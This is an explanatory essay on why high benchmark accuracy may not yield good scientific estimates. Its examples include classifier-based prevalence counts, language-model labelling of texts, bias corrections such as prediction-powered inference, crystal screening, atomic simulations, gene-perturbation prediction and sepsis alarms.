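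Small differences in accuracy can still matter where mistakes have serious consequences. The first- and fifth-ranked models on MATH-500 differ by only one point, but the fifth makes more than twice as many errors (1.8% compared with 0.8%). If the models' errors are independent, this gap is only about 1.4 standard errors on 500 items, and the test would need about 1,000 items for the same gap to reach the usual 95% threshold.

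The best current model may also be missing from a saturated leaderboard. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers reported no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The developers may have omitted these scores because the benchmarks no longer separate strong models, or because of cost or marketing. Whatever the reason, the top model on such a leaderboard is only the best of those whose developers still report a score.

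## Is the most accurate predictor the best tool for a research question?

Benchmarks measure how often a model answers individual items correctly, and the comparisons so far have used the same standard, but researchers often have other goals. An ecologist with a set of moth photographs may only want to know how common each species is, or whether a new kind of street lamp drives moths away, and not which species is in any one photograph.

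### Predicting, estimating and explaining

Predicting an outcome means giving an answer for each item, such as the species name for each photograph. Estimating a quantity means finding one number for the whole collection, such as the share of photographs that show a certain species. Estimating a causal effect means finding how an intervention, such as replacing the street lamps, would change that number.

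Shmueli (2011) writes in *To Explain or to Predict?* that many disciplines use statistical models almost exclusively for causal explanation and assume that a model that explains well must also predict well. People who choose a research tool from a leaderboard make the opposite assumption, that a model that predicts well must also explain well. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial textbook, cites Shmueli and the statistician Leo Breiman on the two goals. It counts economics and psychology among the fields that mainly explain, and language processing among those that mainly predict.

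Prediction and explanation can require different models. *Designing Explainable Predictive Machine Learning Artifacts* (2023) quotes Shmueli and Koppius on why. The aim of explanatory modelling is to minimise bias, while the aim of predictive modelling is to minimise the combination of bias and sampling variance. Suppose a variable with a standard deviation of 1 raises the outcome by 0.05 per unit, and a researcher has 100 observations with noise of standard deviation 1. An estimate of the effect will typically be off by 0.1, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the mean squared error of the predictions. Leaving the variable out adds only 0.05² = 0.0025. The model without the variable therefore predicts better, but anyone who read it as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the variable has no effect.

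### Good predictions from misleading coefficients

A model's coefficients are the weights it gives to its inputs, which are not necessarily the effects of those inputs. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death by 5 percentage points in both mild and severe cases, but doctors give it mostly to severe cases, which make up 80% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones.

| | Deaths, mild cases | Deaths, severe cases | Deaths, all patients |
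|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 5% | 35% | 29% |
| Untreated | 10% | 40% | 16% |

A model whose only input is who took the drug will add 13 points to the predicted risk of treated patients. This prediction is accurate because treated patients at this hospital do die more often, and it would score well on a benchmark made from the hospital's records. But it would mislead a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug, which actually lowers the risk of death. More records from the same hospital wouldn't fix this. Adding severity to the model would, but researchers can't tell from a benchmark score whether they have included every such variable. A randomised trial avoids the problem because it assigns the drug by chance.

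Coefficients can also be arbitrary. If the readings from two weather stations have a correlation of 0.99, a model can put all its weight on either one and predict almost equally well. In *Machine Learning: An Applied Econometric Approach*, Mullainathan and Spiess (2017) fitted the same method to ten parts of a dataset of house values. The resulting models predicted about equally well but relied on different variables.

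### Counting with an imperfect classifier

Researchers often use machine learning only to label their data, and then analyse the labels with ordinary statistics. The classifier's errors carry over into the results. For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 photographs show a certain moth, its true prevalence is 10%. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of those 1,000 that it finds, and its specificity is the share of the other 9,000 that it correctly leaves out.

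| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.99 | 0.965 |
| Moth photographs found | 500 | 700 |
| False alarms | 90 | 315 |
| Wrong labels in total | 590 | 615 |
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 93.85% |
| Estimated prevalence | 5.9% | 10.15% |

Classifier A is more accurate, but its estimate of prevalence is far too low, while B's is nearly right. Accuracy depends on the sum of missed moths and false alarms, whereas the error in the prevalence estimate depends on the difference between them, because each false alarm offsets a missed moth in the count. B misses 300 moths and raises 315 false alarms, so its count is only 15 too high.

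They cancel only at about this prevalence, though. If the moth were in 2% of the photographs, A would estimate 1.98% and B 4.83%. A's estimate would then be much closer, but neither classifier is good at counting in general.

If the researcher knows the sensitivity and specificity, she can correct the estimate. Let π be the true prevalence and q the share of photographs that the classifier flags. The flagged photographs are the moths it found plus the false alarms:

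q = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms with π gives

q = (1 − specificity) + π × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and therefore

π = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For A this is (0.059 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.049 / 0.49 = 10%. For B it is (0.1015 + 0.965 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.965 − 1) = 0.0665 / 0.665 = 10%.

The correction needs score transfer, because the sensitivity and specificity must hold on the researcher's own photographs. If B's sensitivity is 0.70 on the benchmark but 0.60 at her site, B will flag 9.15% of the photographs and the corrected estimate will be 8.5%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 9.15%. *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, a paper on software for identifying animals in camera-trap pictures, suggests a more careful version in which ecologists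 enter the measured error rates into their statistical models as uncertain starting values and allow for animals that never pass in front of the camera.

### How unequal errors create a false effect

Suppose the ecologist compares two kinds of street lamp, and the moth is equally common under both, at 10%. The classifier's specificity is 0.99 under both lamps, but its sensitivity is 0.9 under the white lamp and 0.7 under the yellow one, where the wing pattern is harder to see.

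- White lamp: 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 9.9%
- Yellow lamp: 0.10 × 0.7 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 7.9%

The labels show a two-point difference that doesn't exist, although the classifier is at least 96% accurate under each lamp. With 1,000 photographs per lamp, the false difference is about 1.6 standard errors and might be attributed to chance. With 10,000, it is about 5 standard errors, so collecting more data makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

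If the error rates are the same in both groups, they can't create a difference, but they do make a real one look smaller. By the formula for q, the measured difference is the true difference times (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With classifier A, a true difference of 4 points would therefore appear as about 2.

### A randomised trial with ants

Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks*, tested how much this matters in a real experiment. Ants groom each other to remove dirt and germs. The researchers put one of two kinds of tiny particle, chosen at random, on an ant and filmed it with two nestmates to see how much they groomed it. Experts marked the grooming in all 44 ten-minute videos, which gave the researchers a reference value for the effect, the difference in grooming between the two kinds of particle.

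They then pretended that most of the videos had no expert labels. They trained 6,480 classifiers on top of six pretrained image networks, varying which videos were labelled, the settings and the random starting point. They used each classifier to label the frames, then calculated the effect from those labels.

Some classifiers with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) above 95% still overestimated or underestimated the effect by up to 50%. Accuracy limits the error in the estimated effect but doesn't determine it, because the error also depends on how the wrong labels are distributed. If 5% of all labels are wrong, and the errors are all in one of two equal groups and in the same direction, then 10% of that group's labels are wrong and the estimated effect is off by 10 points. Cadei and colleagues prove that this is the worst case. In the best case, the errors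 cancel and the estimate is exactly right.

They conclude that accuracy is not a proxy for a good estimate of the effect, which is a little too strong. Among 1,620 classifiers trained with few labels, those with higher balanced accuracy on a small validation set tended to have smaller errors in the effect (rank correlation −0.42). This relation disappeared among classifiers with a balanced accuracy above about 90%, the ones a researcher would choose from. The error in the effect on the validation set was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.56. In the most realistic setting, the classifier with the best validation accuracy underestimated the effect by 18%, and the one with the smallest validation error in the effect underestimated it by 11%.

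Two routine choices made the estimates worse. One was labelling only videos from certain batches or camera positions instead of a random selection, which did the most harm when there were few labels. The other was turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers. Suppose a classifier correctly gives every frame a 30% chance of grooming with one particle and a 20% chance with the other. The average probabilities differ by the true 10 points, but if the researcher counts only frames above 50%, both groups have zero grooming and there is no difference between them. Classification leaderboards usually score these yes-or-no answers.

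This is a single experiment with 44 videos, and the team did not retrain the image networks themselves, which might have reduced the bias. Cadei and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial images of digits, for which they had set the true effect. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) uses the ant videos to develop a method whose stated aim is insensitivity to how researchers chose the labelled videos, rather than high accuracy.

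### Conclusions from language model labels

Social scientists increasingly ask language models to label texts, for example to classify sentences in party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published datasets with human labels, and had 18 language models relabel the texts, each with several prompts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran each test once with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

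| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Effects in the wrong direction | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

False positives are a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference. The next two columns are shares of the hypotheses for which the human labels did show one. The overall risk weights both groups equally. Labels from the smallest models led to only slightly fewer wrong conclusions than random labels.

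More accurate labels generally meant fewer wrong conclusions, but the correlation ranged from −0.46 to almost zero depending on the task. In one task, labels with an F1 score of 93% (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms) still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. For several tasks, the language models' labels did worse than labels with the same F1 score and random errors. This fits the lamp example, because errors that depend on the group do more harm than errors spread evenly.

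A general leaderboard was still useful for avoiding the worst models. Models that scored above 50% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had an average risk of 30%, compared with close to 50% for those that scored below 20%.

The 31% figure needs some caution, partly because borderline cases were common among the errors. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model labels give 0.04, that counts as a false positive because the usual threshold for significance is 0.05, although the two results hardly differ. Baumann and colleagues also found errors far from the threshold. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may do better, though the gains within a family shrank as models got larger. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk for Llama models by only 5 points.

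Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated effect was within 10% of the estimate from human labels in only 2.7% of cases. Labeling errors would cause some of this even if error rates were the same in every group, because they shrink the differences between groups. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, every difference shrinks by a fifth.

Researchers can also exploit these errors. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still about 70%.

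### Wildlife estimates from camera traps

A better ImageNet score brings little extra accuracy on camera-trap pictures, as Fang and colleagues found. Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, looked at the next step, from accuracy to ecological results. They had expert labels for 82,300 images from Kenya and 40,308 from Nepal. They trained four image networks on part of each collection, then repeated the training with wrong labels mixed in or with fewer images. From the labels on the remaining images they estimated three things:

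- species richness, the number of species seen at each camera
- occupancy, the probability that a species uses a site, and how it changes with distance from human settlements or with the protection of the land
- activity patterns, the times of day at which a species is active

The choice of network made little difference to the results. The species counts stayed close to the experts' even with 10% wrong training labels or half the training images. One reason is that a species needs only one detection to count as present. If an animal appears in ten photographs at a site and the classifier has an independent 50% chance of detecting it in each, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%.

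The same arithmetic applies to rare species with common look-alikes. If a site has 1,000 photographs of other animals and the classifier mistakes one in 1,000 for the rare species, there is a 63% chance of at least one false detection. Bevan and colleagues found that the estimates for such species were unreliable. The classifiers seem to have confused Grant's gazelle with the far more common Thomson's gazelle, and their labels made Grant's gazelle appear to respond to human settlements in ways the expert labels didn't support. The expert labels also showed higher occupancy outside Nepal's Bardia National Park for the nilgai, an antelope with only 185 training images, but no classifier reproduced this.

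The standard classifier's results did not show that sambar, a species of deer, prefer the national park. Results from some classifiers trained on deliberately damaged data did, but only because those classifiers mislabelled other species as sambar. Across all species, classification accuracy was at best weakly correlated with the accuracy of the occupancy results, and not at all when the damage came from wrong training labels. The correlation was stronger for activity patterns, which need many detections spread over the day.

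Two other camera-trap studies also show that accuracy and usefulness can be only loosely connected. Whytock and colleagues found in *Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data* that a classifier's labels could give results equivalent to experts' for species richness and, in the four species tested, for activity and occupancy. Chan, Brookes and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Application-Specific Evaluation of Vision Models* that this classifier was only 77.6% accurate.

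Chan and colleagues estimated the number of chimpanzees in a national park in Côte d'Ivoire. Chimpanzees that react to the camera distort such estimates, so researchers remove the clips that show a reaction. A classifier for this job had a high mean average precision, 88%, but missed enough of these clips to raise the estimate from 1,680 animals to 2,029. With another standard formula for the chance of detecting an animal, the same classifier raised the estimate by 14% instead of 21%. Both increases are small compared with the survey's uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the manual estimate of 1,680 runs from 578 to 3,235.

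Researchers in this field commonly discard labels with low confidence, as Bevan and colleagues did. Cohen, Schliep and colleagues (2026) warn in *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* that this can introduce bias if confidence is related to what the researchers want to measure. For example, if thin deer were harder to score than plump ones, dropping the low-confidence pictures would make the herd look healthier. They propose instead a statistical model that treats each deer's true condition as unknown and both the human scores and the classifier's confidences as imperfect signs of it.

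### Removing the bias with a random sample

Researchers can also correct for a classifier's errors without knowing its error rates in advance, by labelling a random sample of their own data by hand. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method. To estimate a prevalence, it works as follows:

1. The researcher draws n photographs at random and labels them by hand.
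2. The classifier labels these photographs and the N others.
3. The researcher calculates the classifier's average label on the N others.
4. From this she subtracts the classifier's average error on the n hand-labelled photographs.

If f is the classifier's label and Y the true one, both 0 or 1, then

estimate = (average of f on the N others) − (average of f − Y on the hand-labelled sample)

Classifier A flags 5.9% of photographs on average, and its average error is −4.1 points, so the estimate is 5.9 + 4.1 = 10%. The bias disappears because the random sample has on average the same error as the rest, whatever causes it. The 95% interval is

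estimate ± 1.96 × √(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N)

When N is much larger than n, the width depends mainly on the variance of f − Y, which is the error rate minus the squared bias. A better classifier therefore still gives a narrower interval. With 500 of the 10,000 photographs labelled by hand, the hand labels alone give an interval of ±2.6 points. Adding a classifier that gets only 2% of labels wrong, with its errors evenly balanced, would narrow the interval to ±1.4. Matching that with hand labels alone would take about 1,800 of them. A classifier with balanced errors on 12% of photographs would instead widen the interval from ±2.6 to ±3.1, so for a rare species, adding a classifier that is 88% accurate can give a less precise estimate than using the hand labels alone.

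Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method, design-based supervised learning, for labels from language models. A second model first learns from the hand-labelled texts how to convert the language model's labels into a prediction g of the true label. To avoid overfitting, each text gets its prediction from a version trained on other texts. The researcher then replaces every label with

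g + (R/p) × (Y − g)

where p is the probability that she chose the text for hand labelling, and R is 1 if she did and 0 if not. Suppose g is 0.2, the true label is 1 and p is 0.05. The result is 0.2 if she didn't choose the text and 0.2 + 20 × 0.8 = 16.2 if she did. Neither value makes sense as a label, but their average over the random choice is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 16.2 = 1, the true label. This works for any g, however bad. Because the correction applies to each text, the researcher can use the new values in a regression that compares groups, and unequal errors no longer create a false effect.

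For the two moth classifiers, the choice of correction decides which one is better:

| Method, with 500 hand labels | Interval with classifier A | Interval with classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | ±2.63 points | ±2.63 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.15 points | ±2.26 points |
| Design-based supervised learning, with an ideal g | ±2.09 points | ±2.01 points |

A has the lower error rate, so it does better with prediction-powered inference. B's labels contain slightly more information about where the moths are, which the second model can use. These differences are tiny compared with A's bias of about four points before any correction.

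### What the corrections need and how much they help

Both methods need a random sample of hand-labelled items. Egami and colleagues require that the researcher knows each text's probability of selection and that none is zero, so the researcher can't label only the clear cases. Their method also requires the whole collection to be available at the start. The basic version of prediction-powered inference requires that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same source and that the classifier was trained on other data. An old benchmark from another site can't replace the random sample. The hand labels must also be correct, because both methods treat them as the truth.

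Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on datasets for which they knew the true answer. Treating the predictions as true labels gave intervals that missed it in every application. The corrected intervals needed fewer hand labels than the classical method to establish a finding, though the saving varied:

| Question | Hand labels needed with predictions | Hand labels needed without |
|---|---|---|
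| Are certain protein modifications more common in disordered regions? | 316 | 799 |
| Do more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms? | 189 | 449 |
| Has the Amazon lost forest? | 21 | 35 |
| Is the median level of gene expression above a set value? | 764 | 900 |

Egami and colleagues report tests on 18 datasets. The table shows three in which they estimated how common a category was from about 500 texts, with 100 hand labels. The typical errors are in percentage points, and "coverage" is how often a 95% interval contained the true value.

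| Task | Accuracy of model labels | Typical error, model labels only | Typical error, hand labels only | Typical error, corrected | Coverage, model labels only | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 1% | 96% |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 67% | 94% |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0% | 95% |

The uncorrected labels were closest to the truth for emotion. They were less accurate than the labels for misinformation, but their errors largely cancelled out. The researcher couldn't have known this without hand labels, though, and the uncorrected interval missed the true value a third of the time. For toxicity, the model's labels were so poor that they added almost nothing to the hand labels.

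Baumann and colleagues are less enthusiastic about corrections. In their tests, design-based supervised learning and a similar method greatly reduced false positives, but the rate of missed real effects was up to 60 percentage points higher than with a simple mixture of human and model labels. Using a thousand human labels alone led to a wrong conclusion about 20% of the time, which was a lower error rate on average than any method that used a language model.

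The comparison with the simple mixture is somewhat unfair, because the mixture finds more effects partly by understating uncertainty, and its false positive rate was at least 30%. The result for human labels alone is harder to dismiss, although Baumann and colleagues included datasets in which human labels covered up to 70% of the texts, which left the model little to add. The corrections help most when the collection is far larger than anyone could label and the model's labels are good.

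## Do better scores give better scientific and clinical results?

Researchers who only need a count can correct a classifier's bias by hand-labeling a random sample. But a chemist choosing which crystal to make, or a nurse deciding whether to respond to an alarm, has to act on individual predictions. For them, it matters which cases the model gets wrong, and an average over all cases can hide this.

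### Screening for stable crystals

Chemists can think of far more crystals than anyone could make, so they first calculate which ones are stable. They usually use density functional theory (DFT), a slow quantum-mechanical method for finding a material's energy. They compare the crystal's energy with that of the lowest-energy combination of known materials made of the same elements. The crystal is stable if the difference is zero or negative, and tends to break down into those materials if it is positive. Machine learning models estimate this difference much faster than DFT, so chemists can use them to choose which candidates to check with DFT.

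Papers usually judge such models by their mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and true energy. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2023), in *Matbench Discovery*, showed that a model with a low average error can still recommend many unstable crystals. Take four candidates, with energies in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom:

| Candidate | True energy | Model A | Model B |
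|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −10 | +40 |
| 2 | +15 | −5 | +45 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | −40 |
| 4 | −60 | −60 | −90 |
| Mean absolute error | | 10 | 30 |
| False discoveries | | 2 | 0 |

Model A's errors are 20, 20, 0 and 0, so its mean error is 10. But it calls all four crystals stable, so a chemist who trusts it will waste half the budget. Model B is off by 30 every time but always gets the sign right. Riebesell and colleagues call the region near zero the "triangle of peril", because a model's average error there is larger than the distance to the threshold.

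The benchmark lets models train on about 154,000 known crystals and tests them on 215,488 new ones, of which about 33,000 (15%) are stable. One of the 13 models, CGCNN+P, had a lower mean error than its predecessor CGCNN (113 meV against 138), but only 39% of the crystals it predicted to be stable were, compared with 44% for CGCNN. CGCNN+P's predictions were clustered more tightly around zero, where a small error can change whether a crystal is classed as stable. Predicting the same average energy for every crystal would also have given a lower error than CGCNN's, 124 meV, even though it can't distinguish stable crystals from unstable ones.

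Such reversals were less common than these examples suggest. The rankings of the 13 models by mean error and by F1 for stability had a Kendall's tau of 0.82, and the top seven models were in the same order in both. The size of the search also mattered. Among the candidates that each model ranked as most stable, CHGNet made fewer false discoveries than several models that were more precise over the whole test set.

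A "discovery" in this benchmark is also only a crystal calculated to be stable at absolute zero. Riebesell and colleagues point out that the real material may be disordered in ways that the calculation ignores, and that only about 20,000 of the 33,000 stable crystals remain stable when compared with each other as well as with known materials. The stability labels therefore depend on which materials are included in the comparison. *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026), which recalculates about 190,000 of the test crystals with different DFT settings, notes that a benchmark with a single reference set can't reveal this.

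### Simulating moving atoms

Chemists also use these models to simulate how atoms move. The model predicts the force on every atom, the computer moves the atoms a tiny step, and the model predicts the forces again. Simulating water for 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) takes 500,000 steps. The usual benchmark score, the average force error on a test set, measures only the error in single steps.

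*Forces are not Enough* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) ran full simulations with nine models, and the table shows the results for six of them on water. Diffusion is the rate at which molecules spread out, and its true value in these units was 2.3. The researchers calculated it only for models that stayed stable long enough.

| Model | Force error (meV/Å) | Average time before failure, out of 500 ps | Error in diffusion |
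|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 0.7 | 25 | – |
| GemNet-dT | 1.3 | 7 | – |
| DimeNet | 1.4 | 30 | – |
| NequIP | 1.5 | 500 | 0.18 |
| DeepPot-SE | 5.8 | 247 | 0.04 |
| SphereNet | 16.1 | 500 | 2.23 |

The three models with the lowest force errors all produced simulations that failed early. The models were tested on molecular arrangements from an accurate simulation, which doesn't include the distorted arrangements that a slightly wrong model can produce. For those, the model may predict enormous forces that make the molecules fly apart. Stability didn't guarantee accuracy either, since SphereNet's simulation ran for the full time but got the diffusion rate almost completely wrong.

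Force error was already a useful guide to simulation quality in 2022. Models with lower force errors generally also predicted the movement of lithium in a solid conductor better, and NequIP ranked first for both forces and simulations on four small molecules.

Later work has explained some of the failures. Some models predict forces directly instead of deriving them from a predicted energy. This makes them faster, but their simulated atoms can gain or lose energy when the total should stay constant. Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, trained two versions of the same model. The direct version had a slightly lower force error on a standard dataset of crystals (43.6 against 44.0 meV/Å) but failed to conserve energy. Among models that did conserve energy in a simulation, those with lower test error tended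 to predict heat conduction and atomic vibrations better. They suggest that developers can use test error as a guide once they have checked that a model conserves energy.

Researchers still disagree about what makes a model conserve energy in a simulation. Fu, Wood and colleagues emphasise design choices that keep the predicted energy smooth. *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026) attributes energy conservation mainly to finishing the training, since the energy drifted over a hundred times more with an unfinished version of the same model. Either way, developers have to run a simulation to check whether a model conserves energy.

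The public leaderboard now reflects part of this problem. In November 2026, Matbench Discovery ranked models by a combined score that gave 50% weight to finding stable crystals, 40% to predicting heat conduction and 10% to crystal geometry. A direct-force model called eqV2 M ranked 42nd of 49 on this score, but would have ranked 13th by its F1 score for stability. Its error on heat conduction was 1.77, on a scale from 0 to 2 where 2 is worst. It remains a reasonable choice for a laboratory that only screens for stability. The default ranking leaves out the leaderboard's molecular dynamics score, which *FACTO* (2026) describes as a mix of simulation accuracy and speed.

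A model's force error now predicts the quality of its simulations better than it once did. *Dyna-Mat* (Gawkowski, Artrith and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models with DFT-based simulations of 17 materials. On average, models with lower force errors also reproduced the arrangement and vibration of the atoms better. These models were not reliably better at predicting pressure, perhaps because the pressure data used in training were poor. Some models also did poorly on individual materials. For example, UMA-M-P1, from the newest group of models, had a structural error of 21.5% on a platinum–cobalt alloy, compared with 12.2% for the much older MACE-MP-0.

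The correlation covers several generations of models, so it is less informative about two current models with similar force errors. The test also uses only one reference simulation per material. Still, the correlation gives someone choosing a model today a better reason to look at force errors than the 2022 results did, provided they also test the model on their own material.

A low average error on test items cannot guarantee a good simulation. Ananth and Yue (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, prove this by constructing a model that is almost perfect wherever the material normally goes but has a false low-energy region elsewhere. As the number of atoms grows, the model's average error shrinks exponentially, because test items almost never fall in that region. Yet a simulation can stay trapped there for an exponentially long time, so the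 simulated states hardly overlap with the true ones. Their model is a worst case, and they stress that it doesn't imply that any particular model fails.

*A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) warns that an error of 1 meV per atom against DFT doesn't mean an error of 1 meV against experiment, because DFT has errors of its own. *UniFFBench* (2025) therefore compares models with laboratory measurements, which its introduction describes as almost absent from earlier tests.

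### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

Biologists can switch genes on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of the other genes changes. They can't try every combination, so several groups have trained large neural networks on data from millions of cells to predict these changes. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven such models with deliberately crude prediction rules.

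In the main test, the data covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes that biologists had switched to higher activity. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. One rule simply predicted no change from untreated cells. The other added up the effects of the two genes:

prediction for A and B together = (result with A) + (result with B) − (untreated)

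If a third gene's activity on a logarithmic scale is 5 in untreated cells, 6 with A and 7 with B, the rule predicts 6 + 7 − 5 = 8 with both. The rule uses no data on pairs, yet every model had a clearly larger error.

Biologists are most interested in gene pairs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The additive rule can't find these pairs because it always predicts the sum, but the neural networks were no better at finding them than the rule that predicts no change. On single genes absent from the training data, none of the deep learning models consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of all the training results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a study from Pfizer, also found that a simple baseline beat the leading models.

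Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues suggest that the networks may have looked state of the art because the original comparisons were too easy. One method the networks were compared with was never designed to predict the effects of new genes, and in another comparison a linear model seems to have predicted no change for any new gene. To make their own comparison fair, they asked the networks' developers to review the code, though they used only four datasets, all from cancer cells. A linear model first trained on the same kind of experiment in another type of cell consistently did best on new single genes, which suggests that relevant data helped more than a large model did.

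Miller and colleagues replied in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that the poor results came largely from the metrics. *Diversity by Design* (2025) explains that most genes barely respond to a given genetic change, so averaging the error over all genes can favor a model that predicts almost no change. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 genes change by one unit each. A rule that predicts no change has a mean squared error of 10 × 1² / 1000 = 0.010. A model that is off by 0.11 on every gene has a higher error, 0.11² = 0.012, even though it identifies all ten genes that change. On those ten genes alone, the errors are 1 for the rule and 0.012 for the model.

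The proposed remedy gives more weight to genes that respond strongly. Its second part, which Palla describes in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, is a "positive control" made by resampling real cells that had the same treatment. The control shows how good a score can get, so researchers can check that a metric separates good predictions from useless ones before using it to rank models.

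This is a good objection to averaging over all genes, but it doesn't fully answer Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, who also measured errors on only the most strongly changed genes and got the same overall result for pairs. Metrics can also make a prediction look better than it is. *Systema* compares three established methods with simple averages on ten datasets and finds that the methods and the averages perform about equally well. Treated cells often differ from untreated ones in similar ways whichever gene the biologist changed, so a prediction can score well by capturing only this shared difference. *Systema* therefore measures whether a model can tell one gene's effect from another's.

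Newer tests have not settled the dispute. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) finds that all the models it tests can reproduce a cell's overall gene activity, but that predicting changes in that activity remains hard, especially on the largest dataset. Which model did best depended on whether the metric covered the strongly affected genes or the broader shift. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, considers the question unresolved and advises choosing metrics for the intended application. For example, a laboratory choosing ten genes to test next should score models on the ten genes each model ranks highest.

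### Sepsis alarms

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software manages patient records at many US hospitals, supplies a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alarm threshold they studied, the model raised an alarm in 18% of all stays but still missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alarm in eight was correct.

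According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of this first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in November 2022. The main changes, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, are that it uses boosted trees and trains on each hospital's own data, whereas the first version gave its inputs the same fixed weights at every hospital.

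The new version of the sepsis model scores much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. But it also reports that staff received a great many alarms, most of them false.

These findings are compatible because AUC doesn't depend on how common sepsis is. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with sepsis and raises no alarm for 85% of the others. If its scores follow normal distributions of equal width in the two groups, its AUC is about 0.91. Among 10,000 patients, 200 of them with sepsis, it will raise 160 correct alarms and 0.15 × 9,800 = 1,470 false ones. About nine in ten alarms are false, and staff who learn this may start to ignore them all.

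AUC also leaves out timing. The model updates its score throughout a stay, and many studies evaluate it using each patient's highest score. An alarm shortly before doctors would have noticed the sepsis anyway then counts as much as one six hours earlier. A hospital would learn more from the number of false alarms per shift and the hours of warning. It would need a trial to learn whether the alarms save lives.

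### Competitions in medical imaging

The winner of a competition can also depend on the choice of metric. In *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) reviewed 150 competitions in tasks such as outlining tumours on scans. They found that a method's rank often changed with the test images, the rule for combining scores, or the expert who drew the reference outlines. Some organisers also misunderstood their metrics. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* cites an analysis of 138 competitions, in three of which the organisers had unknowingly counted the same metric twice under different names.

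A stable ranking can still reward the wrong thing. The most common metric for outlines is the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × overlap / (size of the predicted area + size of the true area)

Suppose a scan shows one tumour of 10,000 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and another of 100. Method A outlines the large tumour perfectly but misses the small one, so it scores 20,000 / 20,100 = 0.995. Method B finds both but covers only 90% of each, so it scores 18,180 / 19,190 = 0.947. Method A scores higher, although a surgeon would much rather know about the second tumour. For planning radiation around a single known tumour, the precise outline might matter more.

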